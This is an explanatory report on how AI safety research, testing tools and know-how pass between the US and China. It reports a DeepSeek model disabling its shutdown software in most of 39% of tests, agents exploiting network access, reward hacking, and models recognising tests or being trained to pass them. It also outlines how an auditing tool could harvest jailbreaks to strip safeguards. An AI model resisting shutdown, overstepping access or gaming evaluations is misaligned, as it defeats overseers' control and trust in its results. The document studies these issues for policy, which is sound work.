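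Rivals can also learn through theft, which can expose information that a model's answers don't contain. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Ding in October. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

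The downside of sharing is limited to what the rival learns that it would not have learned otherwise. A government can still have good reason to withhold research that a rival might eventually copy or steal, because copying takes time and money, and stolen information may be incomplete.

### How to limit each risk

Supporters of sharing can answer worries about capability by starting with methods that are already public. Explaining RLHF to a company that has used it for years won't make the best models more powerful or reduce anyone's lead, but it won't do much for safety either. Prior publication works best as an argument against new restrictions on old methods, but doesn't settle how to handle a new method that would improve both safety and performance.

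Rivals can limit the subject of newer work so that neither learns much about the other's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Two countries could similarly agree to verify only how much computing power was used in a training run.

Limiting the subject can protect other secrets too. Researchers could jointly test whether models produce false or biased statements, and leave out tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Early trials suggest they could also run tests in secure computing environments that keep the test questions private. But the subjects that are easiest to share may have little to do with the worst accidents. For example, discussing only bias would do nothing to stop a rival's model from helping someone build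 a weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against sabotage by developing verification systems in the open. Anyone could inspect the code, and the developers could pay large rewards for finding hidden flaws. This should work reasonably well for ordinary software, but it is less reassuring for a trained model, such as a filter or a reward model, because the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Rivals could reduce this danger by exchanging written methods and training their own models on their own data.

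## How much AI safety research already passes between the United States and China?

Researchers in the United States and China cite each other's safety papers and sometimes write papers together. Several groups have counted these papers and citations, but most of the counts cover far more than alignment research, and they can't show what a developer did after reading a paper.

### Papers from each country

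The Emerging Technology Observatory runs an online research database called the Research Almanac. For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with at least one author at an American organisation (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation (12%). Articles with authors in both countries count towards both figures.

American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. If each had grown at a steady rate, American researchers would have published about 1,500 papers in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese researchers about 460 and 2,100. The six-year totals therefore probably make the current gap look wider than it is.

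The American papers averaged 48.1 citations each and the Chinese papers 35.5. Some of this difference may be because more of the Chinese papers are recent and have had less time to be cited. In what appears to be the most-cited tenth of papers, 30% had American authors and 16% had Chinese authors. Tsinghua University had the most papers of any organisation in this group, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's papers averaged more than twice as many citations.

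ETO's older figures gave the United States a much larger share. The table compares the current edition with ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered earlier years. Asterisks mark figures calculated from ETO's shares or totals.

| Years covered | All safety articles | With American authors | With Chinese authors | Most-cited articles, American and Chinese shares |
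|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% (12,000*) | 12% (3,600*) | 58% and 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% (13,500*) | 12% (5,400*) | 44% and 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000* | 21% (11,829) | 12% (6,772) | 30% and 16% |

ETO's method must have changed between the last two editions. The American count fell by about 1,700, although ETO's own growth figures imply that replacing 2018 with 2024 should have added about a thousand papers. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations. The sources seem to have changed too, since CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes a collection drawn from six databases and ETO's *Documentation* now lists five. ETO doesn't say how much each change contributed. The figures therefore don't establish that America's share has halved. They are safer for comparing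 two countries within one edition than for following one country across editions.

Even within an edition, the numbers are rough because some papers have no recorded country and ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese, which could lower China's count. The ten leading countries account for at most 57% of the papers in the latest edition. The rest come from other countries or from authors whose country ETO doesn't know.

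ETO also defines safety very broadly. Its prominent clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from). To find the papers, its analysts wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says that, for each rule they kept, at least 74% of the papers it picked out in a test set were about safety. They then used the rules to train a model that sorted all the other papers. ETO warns that this model sometimes includes papers unrelated to safety.

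### A narrower count of Chinese research

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses a much stricter definition. It covers papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024, and counts only those with substantial contributions from Chinese authors that concern frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. By this count, Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months of the period, up from 6 a month in the seven months before.

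Fifteen papers a month is about 180 a year. If growth was steady, ETO's figures imply roughly 1,600 Chinese papers in 2023 and 2,100 in 2024, about ten times as many. Most of this gap comes from differences in definition, so ETO's total greatly overstates the amount of Chinese safety research on the most advanced models.

Concordia's examples also show how research passes between the two countries. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese academy worked on improving Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles. A group at Peking University worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V resisted manipulated images, and the results could help the American companies fix their products.

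Some research has also passed from China to the United States. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included a ByteDance paper about *unlearning* (removing something a model has learned) in its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Bucknall and colleagues also cite *Safe RLHF*, from Peking University.

Some papers are hard to assign to one country. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the ByteDance researchers whose safety work Concordia counted were based in the United States. Their papers could count as Chinese research, American research or a transfer between the two, depending on whether one classifies them by employer or location.

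In 2024, alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's collection, which had little on the interpretability of frontier models. Chinese researchers may have begun to fill that gap. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, covers new Chinese papers on interpretability and on the security of AI agents, and a 2025 issue covered work on AI deception. A newsletter's selection can't show how common such papers are, but their subjects closely match those that Western alignment researchers study.

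Most of the leading groups Concordia identified were in universities. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. ChinaTalk argues that lack of money limits Chinese work on AI risk more than lack of interest does, because charity law and limits on foreign funding leave few independent organisations to employ researchers who care about it. If so, American researchers looking for Chinese partners will mostly find them in universities and state-backed institutes.

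### Papers written together

Co-authors usually exchange drafts, data and advice that never reach the published paper, so a joint paper is better evidence of contact than a citation. Using ETO's data, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers, and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with reasonably complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

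Under this method, a paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. The papers behind China's lead therefore include some from larger international projects, as well as those by American and Chinese researchers alone.

Joint American and Chinese work on AI in general grew quickly before the recent tensions. Stanford HAI's *China and United States Unlikely Partners AI* reports 9,660 joint papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. The next most productive pair, the United States and the United Kingdom, produced 3,560. Joint American and Chinese research across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, but the title of ETO's *US-China research falling, not AI* indicates that joint AI research didn't fall.

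More recent accounts, though not specific to safety, describe declining scientific collaboration between the two countries. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites associate professor Marina Zhang, who says the share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers has been declining. Scientific American reports an analysis of papers from 2013 to 2023 that attributes a drop in China's international scientific collaboration since the pandemic to falling partnerships with the United States.

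The number of joint papers can rise while their share of each country's research falls. For example, this happens if joint papers double while each country's total output triples. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found something like this in almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The number of joint American and Chinese papers rose, but it fell increasingly short of what the two countries' size would predict.

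The estimate comes from comparing the real number of joint papers for each pair of countries with the number in random networks. In those networks, each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers, but the partners varied. Raw counts can mislead because large producers write a lot of papers with everyone. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but it accounted for 5% of Italy's joint papers and about 15% of Tunisia's.

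The United States and China can therefore be each other's most frequent partners and still work together less than expected of two such large producers of research. The raw count matters more for judging whether any knowledge passes between them. The comparison with chance is more useful for judging whether something is limiting their collaboration, though it can't show whether the cause is security policy, distance, language or a preference for colleagues at home.

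Conference figures show little about safety research unless someone sorts the papers by subject. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among their authors, ahead of Google. Most of those papers were not about safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted at NeurIPS and two similar conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classed 4.2% of all the papers as safety research, and 8.3% of those from 2026. Joint US-Chinese papers could therefore become more common at such a conference even if joint safety papers became rarer.

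Chinese researchers may stop attending the same conferences as Americans. The Wire China quotes a scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee who wrote on a Chinese social network, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If Chinese researchers moved to separate conferences, Americans could still read their papers but would have fewer chances to meet them.

### Who cites whom

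Citations reach further than joint papers, because a researcher can cite someone they have never met. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 million papers in all fields from 2000 to 2022. It estimates how strongly researchers in each country prefer to cite work from each other country, after allowing for how much the cities in both countries publish and how far apart those cities are.

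Wu and colleagues found that Chinese researchers were much more inclined to cite American work than American researchers were to cite Chinese work. Americans cited Chinese papers about as often as the model would predict if they had no particular preference for them. Researchers in both countries preferred to cite work from their own country. The tendency of Chinese and American researchers to write papers together, already weak, had declined since 2015.

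Gallo and colleagues, who studied only AI, found that citations between the two countries also fell increasingly below what chance would predict. They combined citations in both directions, so their result can't show whether the imbalance exists in AI. Wu and colleagues found the imbalance across the broad disciplines they examined, but didn't separate AI from other subjects. Neither study isolates safety research, though the imbalance probably exists there too, since many of the best-known methods and arguments came from American laboratories.

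If Chinese safety researchers read more American papers than Americans read Chinese ones, they currently learn more from open publication than Americans do. An opponent of sharing could call this an advantage for China. Americans could reduce it without withholding anything by reading more of the Chinese papers that are already free.

Research can also pass through other countries, which a count of direct links would miss. A Canadian laboratory, for example, might develop an American idea and then publish it with Chinese colleagues. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had been building closer research ties with both the United States and China. The United Kingdom and Germany had moved closer to the United States and further from China, which may be making them less useful as links.

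Knowledge also crosses borders when researchers move. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who had moved to another country once. After moving, they wrote far fewer papers with colleagues in their old country, but the pattern of citations to their work changed little. A Chinese researcher who returns home from an American laboratory could bring back years of experience while writing fewer joint papers. Anyone measuring exchange by co-authorship would then see a decline just after a good deal of knowledge had crossed the border.

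### Western essays in Chinese media

Arguments about AI risk also reach people who don't read technical papers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays that predict AI far more capable than people within a few years. The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

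Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers each, and coverage of the other two reached hundreds of thousands. These are estimates based on page views, and some readers may not have finished the articles. Most of the coverage came from technology and financial outlets and from popular accounts on the messaging service WeChat. State-affiliated organisations paid less attention, although the state media outlet The Paper covered two of the essays.

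About 85% of the sources summarised the essays without taking a position on them, but only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

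According to AI Frontiers, editors and writers probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in mainland China and some outlets discussed the passages about China. The warnings about losing control of AI mostly survived. American participants in unofficial talks can therefore expect well-read Chinese counterparts to know the main arguments about loss of control, but those counterparts may not have seen what the same essays say about China.

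Readers can know an argument without accepting it. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down, China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, said on the podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The essays are also forecasts and policy arguments, so a million readers might learn from them why an AI system could deceive its developers, but not how to stop it.

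### From reading to practice

There is good evidence that Chinese researchers know a lot of American safety work and often build on it. American researchers know some Chinese work, but probably less. It is much harder to establish whether any of this has made either country's models safer.

Research on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, shows why. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a well-known example from OpenAI in 2016. A model playing a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on rewarding coding agents and concluded that developers can't simply patch reward hacking, because it follows from sustained training towards an imperfect goal. The two companies were working on the same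 problem, but the Qwen team could have learned about it from OpenAI, from other Chinese researchers or from its own training runs, and a citation alone wouldn't show which of these had influenced its methods.

The people who write safety papers often aren't the people who release models, and China's growing number of safety papers has not led its companies to report safety results routinely. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models it reviewed from nine leading Chinese companies, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

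A better way to measure influence would be to trace one method at a time. Researchers could choose a safety technique first published by an American laboratory, look for it in the technical reports of later Chinese models, and ask the engineers where they learned it. They could then test whether those models behaved better than the same company's earlier ones. They could do the same for Chinese techniques in American models. Evidence that a company had installed a rival country's safety software would also help, provided that its engineers used it.

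## Do open-source safety tools reach rival developers, and are they used?

Open-source software is code that anyone can download, read and change. If a researcher in London puts a safety-testing tool online, a developer in Beijing can use it without any contact between them. This probably makes open-source software the broadest way for rivals to share safety research. It is much harder to tell whether the developer uses the tool and whether its models become safer as a result.

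UK AISI released its testing tool, Inspect, in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Nobody has to sign an agreement or explain why they want it. Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models* called it the first state-backed platform of its kind to be open to the public. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, hoped Inspect would become a "building block" for other institutes and universities, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

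Authors can't take a tool back once other people have copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually removed it, but it still circulates widely. Authors can stop supplying updates, though, and an old copy of a testing tool becomes less useful as companies change how outside software connects to their models. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dated 26 September, is one of many updates to its testing tool, Inspect.

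### What the tools do

Inspect runs tests on language models and records the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* website describes its main parts. A tester starts with a dataset of tasks. A *solver* controls how the model works on each task, for example by giving it a prompt or letting it use a web browser. A *scorer* then marks the result, sometimes by having another model grade it. If the model writes programs during a test, Inspect can run them in a sandbox, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

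The American agency CAISI used Inspect, a British tool, in its assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Because the model's weights are public, CAISI could run it on cloud servers without DeepSeek's participation. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and, for the longer tasks, an agent that comes with Inspect.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests AI models for bad behaviour that a fixed list of questions might miss. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation, such as an AI assistant at a company finding evidence of fraud. A model called the auditor plays the user, invents the tools and documents the situation needs, and talks to the model being tested, known as the target. A third model, the judge, reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with a harmful request.

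Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) shows how much of this work is automatic. Researchers ran each target on 181 seed instructions with two auditors, which produced 362 conversations. Three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 sets of scores for each target. People still need to read some of the conversations, because a score doesn't show why a model misbehaved.

In 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company. The new version separates the auditor from the target, which makes each easier to modify. An add-on called Dish tests the target with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers would use.

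A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks messages to and from a chatbot while people are using it. It labels the messages by type of harm so that the operator can block the dangerous ones. Developers can download one such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard.

Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek-R1, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, and released the new model on GitHub and several other platforms. It blocked nearly all of 14 common threats, but only a little over 40% of attempted jailbreaks. Its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematical reasoning were within 1% of the original's.

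Chinese researchers also publish tests that foreign developers could use. PACEbench, from Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions, measures whether a model can carry out realistic cyberattacks. The model has to move through several computers, exploit weaknesses in combination and get past real defences. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that none of seven leading models could bypass defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. Models have improved at hacking since then, so the test itself is now more useful than that result. It is unclear whether developers outside China have adopted it.

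### From a download to a safer model

A Chinese developer that downloads Petri to test a new model before release must first choose which models will act as auditor and judge. Anthropic's comparison used Claude and GPT-5.1 as auditors and added Gemini as a judge. A Chinese company may not have authorised access to these models. It could use Chinese ones instead, but its scores would then not be comparable with Anthropic's, and a weaker judge might miss subtle deception.

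The developer would also need to translate and adapt the seed instructions. Anthropic found that conversations became more realistic when the instructions gave specific names and places and enough background to stop the auditor inventing implausible details. A translated story about an office in Ohio could make the test easier for a Chinese model to detect. Some situations, such as conflicts between an employee's professional duties and conscience, also depend on local law.

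Adaptation can change what a tool measures. Huawei's model refuses to produce "politically sensitive content" as well as toxic speech and encouragement of crime. China Media Project describes Chinese standards that test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A developer could run such tests in Inspect as easily as tests for cyberattacks, so an American who knew only that the developer used Inspect would not know which kind it had run.

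Next, someone has to act on the results. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a testing group in Beijing, published 34 evaluations of the latest DeepSeek model. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A developer could easily add that command to the model's standing instructions. It could also retrain the model, delay its release or ignore the finding.

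DeepSeek's own technical papers show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* DeepSeek says it solved the problem with a "risk control system", but when people at the China Media Project tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, they easily obtained instructions for making anthrax and napalm. A control system on the company's website also can't protect people from downloaded copies of the model.

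The process can therefore fail even if the tool works well. The developer might use an unreliable judge, test for the wrong thing, or release the model before anyone has read the results. It might also fix the problem on its own website but not in the weights it gives away.

### Evidence that Chinese developers use them

Direct evidence that leading Chinese developers test their models with Inspect or Petri is hard to find. The best-documented users are Western. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

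Public counts of stars, forks and downloads are weak evidence of whether rival developers use a safety tool. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 1,281 stars and 286 forks for Inspect on GitHub. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy that someone can modify. Neither shows which country a person works in or whether they ever ran a test. Download counts can overstate use, because a company's computers may download the same package every time they rebuild their software. They can also understate it, because a company could download the package once and share it with hundreds of engineers.

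There is better evidence that Chinese researchers know the work behind the tools. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes presentations in which Chinese researchers cited earlier work by UK AISI and the American testing group METR as inspiration. ChinAI found that a report from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, cited a German study of jailbreaks and an international list of security flaws in language models. A researcher can learn a method from a paper and write new code for it, so Western tools may have influenced Chinese tests that contain none of their code.

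CAICT has said that Chinese and foreign tests use similar approaches but cover different topics. Foreign tests focus more on severe risks from advanced models, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. That difference narrowed in February 2026, when CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks.

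Fangcun's assessment also shows that a Chinese group can run demanding tests on AI agents. Fangcun paid for the work without help from DeepSeek and used the same public access as any customer. The Straits Times doesn't name the software used in the tests, so it's unclear whether Fangcun used a foreign tool.

### How many developers publish safety results

According to Concordia AI, only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion, who cites the figure in The Korea Times, doesn't list the companies or explain what Concordia counted as a result. The figure is therefore a rough indication that publication is uneven, but it can't be used to compare companies.

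SemiAnalysis' much lower figure, 3.6% of Chinese releases, is compatible with Concordia's. Concordia measured the share of developers that published at least one result in a year, while SemiAnalysis measured the share of individual releases since 2021 that had published results. If a company released 50 models and published results for one, it would count fully in Concordia's figure, but only 2% of its releases would count in SemiAnalysis'.

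Neither figure covers private checks, which some companies seem to make. Colville found Chinese technical papers that described agents exploiting network access and sometimes crashing a company's internal systems. The developers must have been monitoring their agents to some extent to notice this. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with no mention of safety tests, Transformer pointed out that outsiders could not know whether it had run any.

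According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Free tools make such tests cheaper to run, but a developer still needs questions that test for dangerous capabilities and people who can judge the answers.

A developer could show that a shared tool had helped by reporting which version it used, what it changed after the tests, and how the model then scored on the same tests. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its training methods.

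### Could the tools help people remove safeguards?

A tool that searches for a model's weaknesses can help someone exploit them. An attacker could have Petri's auditor try hundreds of conversations, keep the ones in which the target model complied with a harmful request, and use them as jailbreaks. Someone with access to the model's weights could also train it on those conversations until it stopped refusing.

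This adds little danger for open-weight models, because people can already remove their safeguards easily, a task Transformer calls trivial. CAICT's tests of 15 Chinese open-source coding models also suggest that many attackers wouldn't need an auditing tool. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attacks on their safeguards.

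An auditing tool could help an attacker more with a closed model than an open one, because a closed model's safeguards are harder to remove. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for repeated attempts and ban the user. OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after the project tried just one of the prompts that had worked on DeepSeek.

### Could developers train their models to pass?

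Petri's seed instructions are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well in those situations. The model might then score better without being any safer in others. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. These scores may reflect real progress, training on the test, or both. Either way, HarmBench now barely distinguishes between these models.

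Petri is harder to memorise than a fixed list of questions, because the auditor can take the same situation in different directions. Developers can also write new seed instructions and keep them private, but this only helps if they want an honest result. An outside tester such as Fangcun has more reason to keep its questions secret.

A model can also distort its score by recognising that it is being tested. To make Petri's conversations less obviously artificial, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce unstated suspicions.

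The extra realism also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, partly because they no longer noticed the opportunities that Anthropic had planted. A developer that saw only the improved score might conclude that its model had become more cautious. Fangcun's results for DeepSeek's model were also hard to interpret, because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

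### Could shared code hide a backdoor?

Governments may not want their developers to run a rival's software alongside their most valuable models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have warned that China lacks adequate ways to monitor foreign open-source models for backdoors. An official could raise the same concern about a foreign testing tool, which may handle confidential results.

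Ordinary mistakes can create similar risks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's change log, Inspect's command for rescoring old results no longer automatically loads code files named in a results log. Before this change, a log from an untrustworthy partner could have made Inspect load code that the user hadn't chosen. Nothing suggests that anyone planted this flaw.

The fix also supports the case for open code, because users anywhere could read about the problem and check the change. A cautious developer can review one version, keep a copy and run it on computers without internet access. Inspect's sandbox alone wouldn't be enough, since it isolates the programs that the tested model writes, not Inspect itself. However, a developer that stays with an old version misses later security fixes.

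Moving Petri to Meridian Labs may reassure rival companies that worry about Anthropic. It would probably do less to reassure a Chinese official who distrusts Western software in general.

### Would a careless developer bother?

Free tools save money only for developers that would otherwise have paid to run the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe, although all three could download Inspect and Petri. This is a strong reason not to expect much from free software alone, whether the developer is American or Chinese.

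Some Chinese developers show interest in safety. Inferential Gap (2026) credits Z.ai with two of the most significant moves on frontier safety by any Chinese developer, both in the summer of 2026. AI Safety in China later covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and new limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. Free tools are most likely to help companies like these, which have some motivation but may lack time or staff.

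Outsiders can also use the tools when a developer won't. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that open-weight models are easier for independent groups to examine than closed ones. A university or a worried customer could therefore test most leading Chinese models without permission. But the lack of money that ChinaTalk describes still limits independent groups in China, which have to pay for computing time and skilled staff even when the software is free.

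Regulators and state-backed testers could give developers a stronger reason to use safety tools. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. But according to ChinAI, the state-backed tester CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, issues certificates and publicises the results. Zhou Bowen, who chairs a new AI safety group at China's main standards body, has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's test results. If countries did recognise them, a Chinese company could use one set of tests to satisfy customers and regulators abroad, and a tool that both sides already trusted would be more useful to it.

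## What safety know-how is missing from published work?

Anyone can download a tool for testing AI models, but using it involves setting it up, noticing when it has gone wrong and deciding what a strange result means. Experienced researchers often do this well without being able to explain how. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". Hardly anyone who can ride a bicycle, for example, could teach it with a list of instructions.

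If much of safety research depends on tacit knowledge of this kind, publishing a method helps a rival less than it appears to. That should reassure people who worry about leaks, but it also means that published papers would do less to make a rival's AI safer.

### Learning to build a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. It wasn't especially difficult to build. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

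Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports. Each successful laboratory had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Four of the 12 links he traced involved someone moving for a long period.

Often, the experts didn't know that the missing details were important. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both kinds worked.

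Some physicists also withheld information on purpose. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which concealed a good deal because visitors didn't know what to ask. The most advanced British laboratory was also the most helpful, and Collins thinks this was because it had the least to fear from the others. An AI developer with a lead of only a few months has more to fear from sharing.

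This was a small study of one device, and Collins accepted that somebody might eventually build the laser from publications. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result.

### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments had strong reasons to copy them quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing them depends on skills that people pass to one another. If all the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to partly reinvent them.

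*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, uses the Soviet bomb as its main example. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

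Missing know-how wasn't the only cause of the delay. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and we can't tell from the history how much of the delay each problem caused. Designing a bomb may also be easier than building one. In an American experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a bomb using only unclassified information, but they didn't have to build it.

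The part of the argument closest to AI is that a program can contain most of what a field knows and still need an expert to use it. American weapons laboratories wrote programs of up to a million lines to help with design. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs didn't remove the need for human judgment, and only a few dozen people in the country had full experience.

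### What AI researchers leave out

Developers usually describe the safety of a new model in a *model card* or a longer *system card*. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90% of them, but the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half. The best reports included much more detail. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered attempts by outsiders to break the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 covered reward hacking and interpretability.

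Even a detailed report can omit things that another developer would need:

- **Failed attempts.** Researchers usually publish the version that worked. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier ones may repeat them, or give up too soon because failure looks like proof that the method is wrong.
- **Training data and settings.** Two teams can follow the same recipe and get different models because they used different examples or trained for longer.
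- **Instructions to graders.** A person or model marking answers needs to know, for instance, whether a refusal followed by a useful hint counts as a refusal.
- **The treatment of ambiguous results.** If a model deletes a file it was told to keep, someone has to decide whether it misunderstood, malfunctioned or was trying to hide something.
- **Escalation.** A system card may announce that a model passed its tests without explaining whom a worried tester could contact, or who could stop the release.

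Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gaps. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to report the test, the score, how they calculated the score and how they prompted the model, so that others can repeat the work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds a checklist that covers which model acted as judge and whether the developer repeated its safety tests after distillation. The checklist is particularly useful for open-weight models, because other companies build on them.

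These proposals should make results easier to check, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers might present thorough paperwork as evidence of thorough testing. Even a complete, correct form could leave a reader unable to judge a borderline case.

### Secrets and skills

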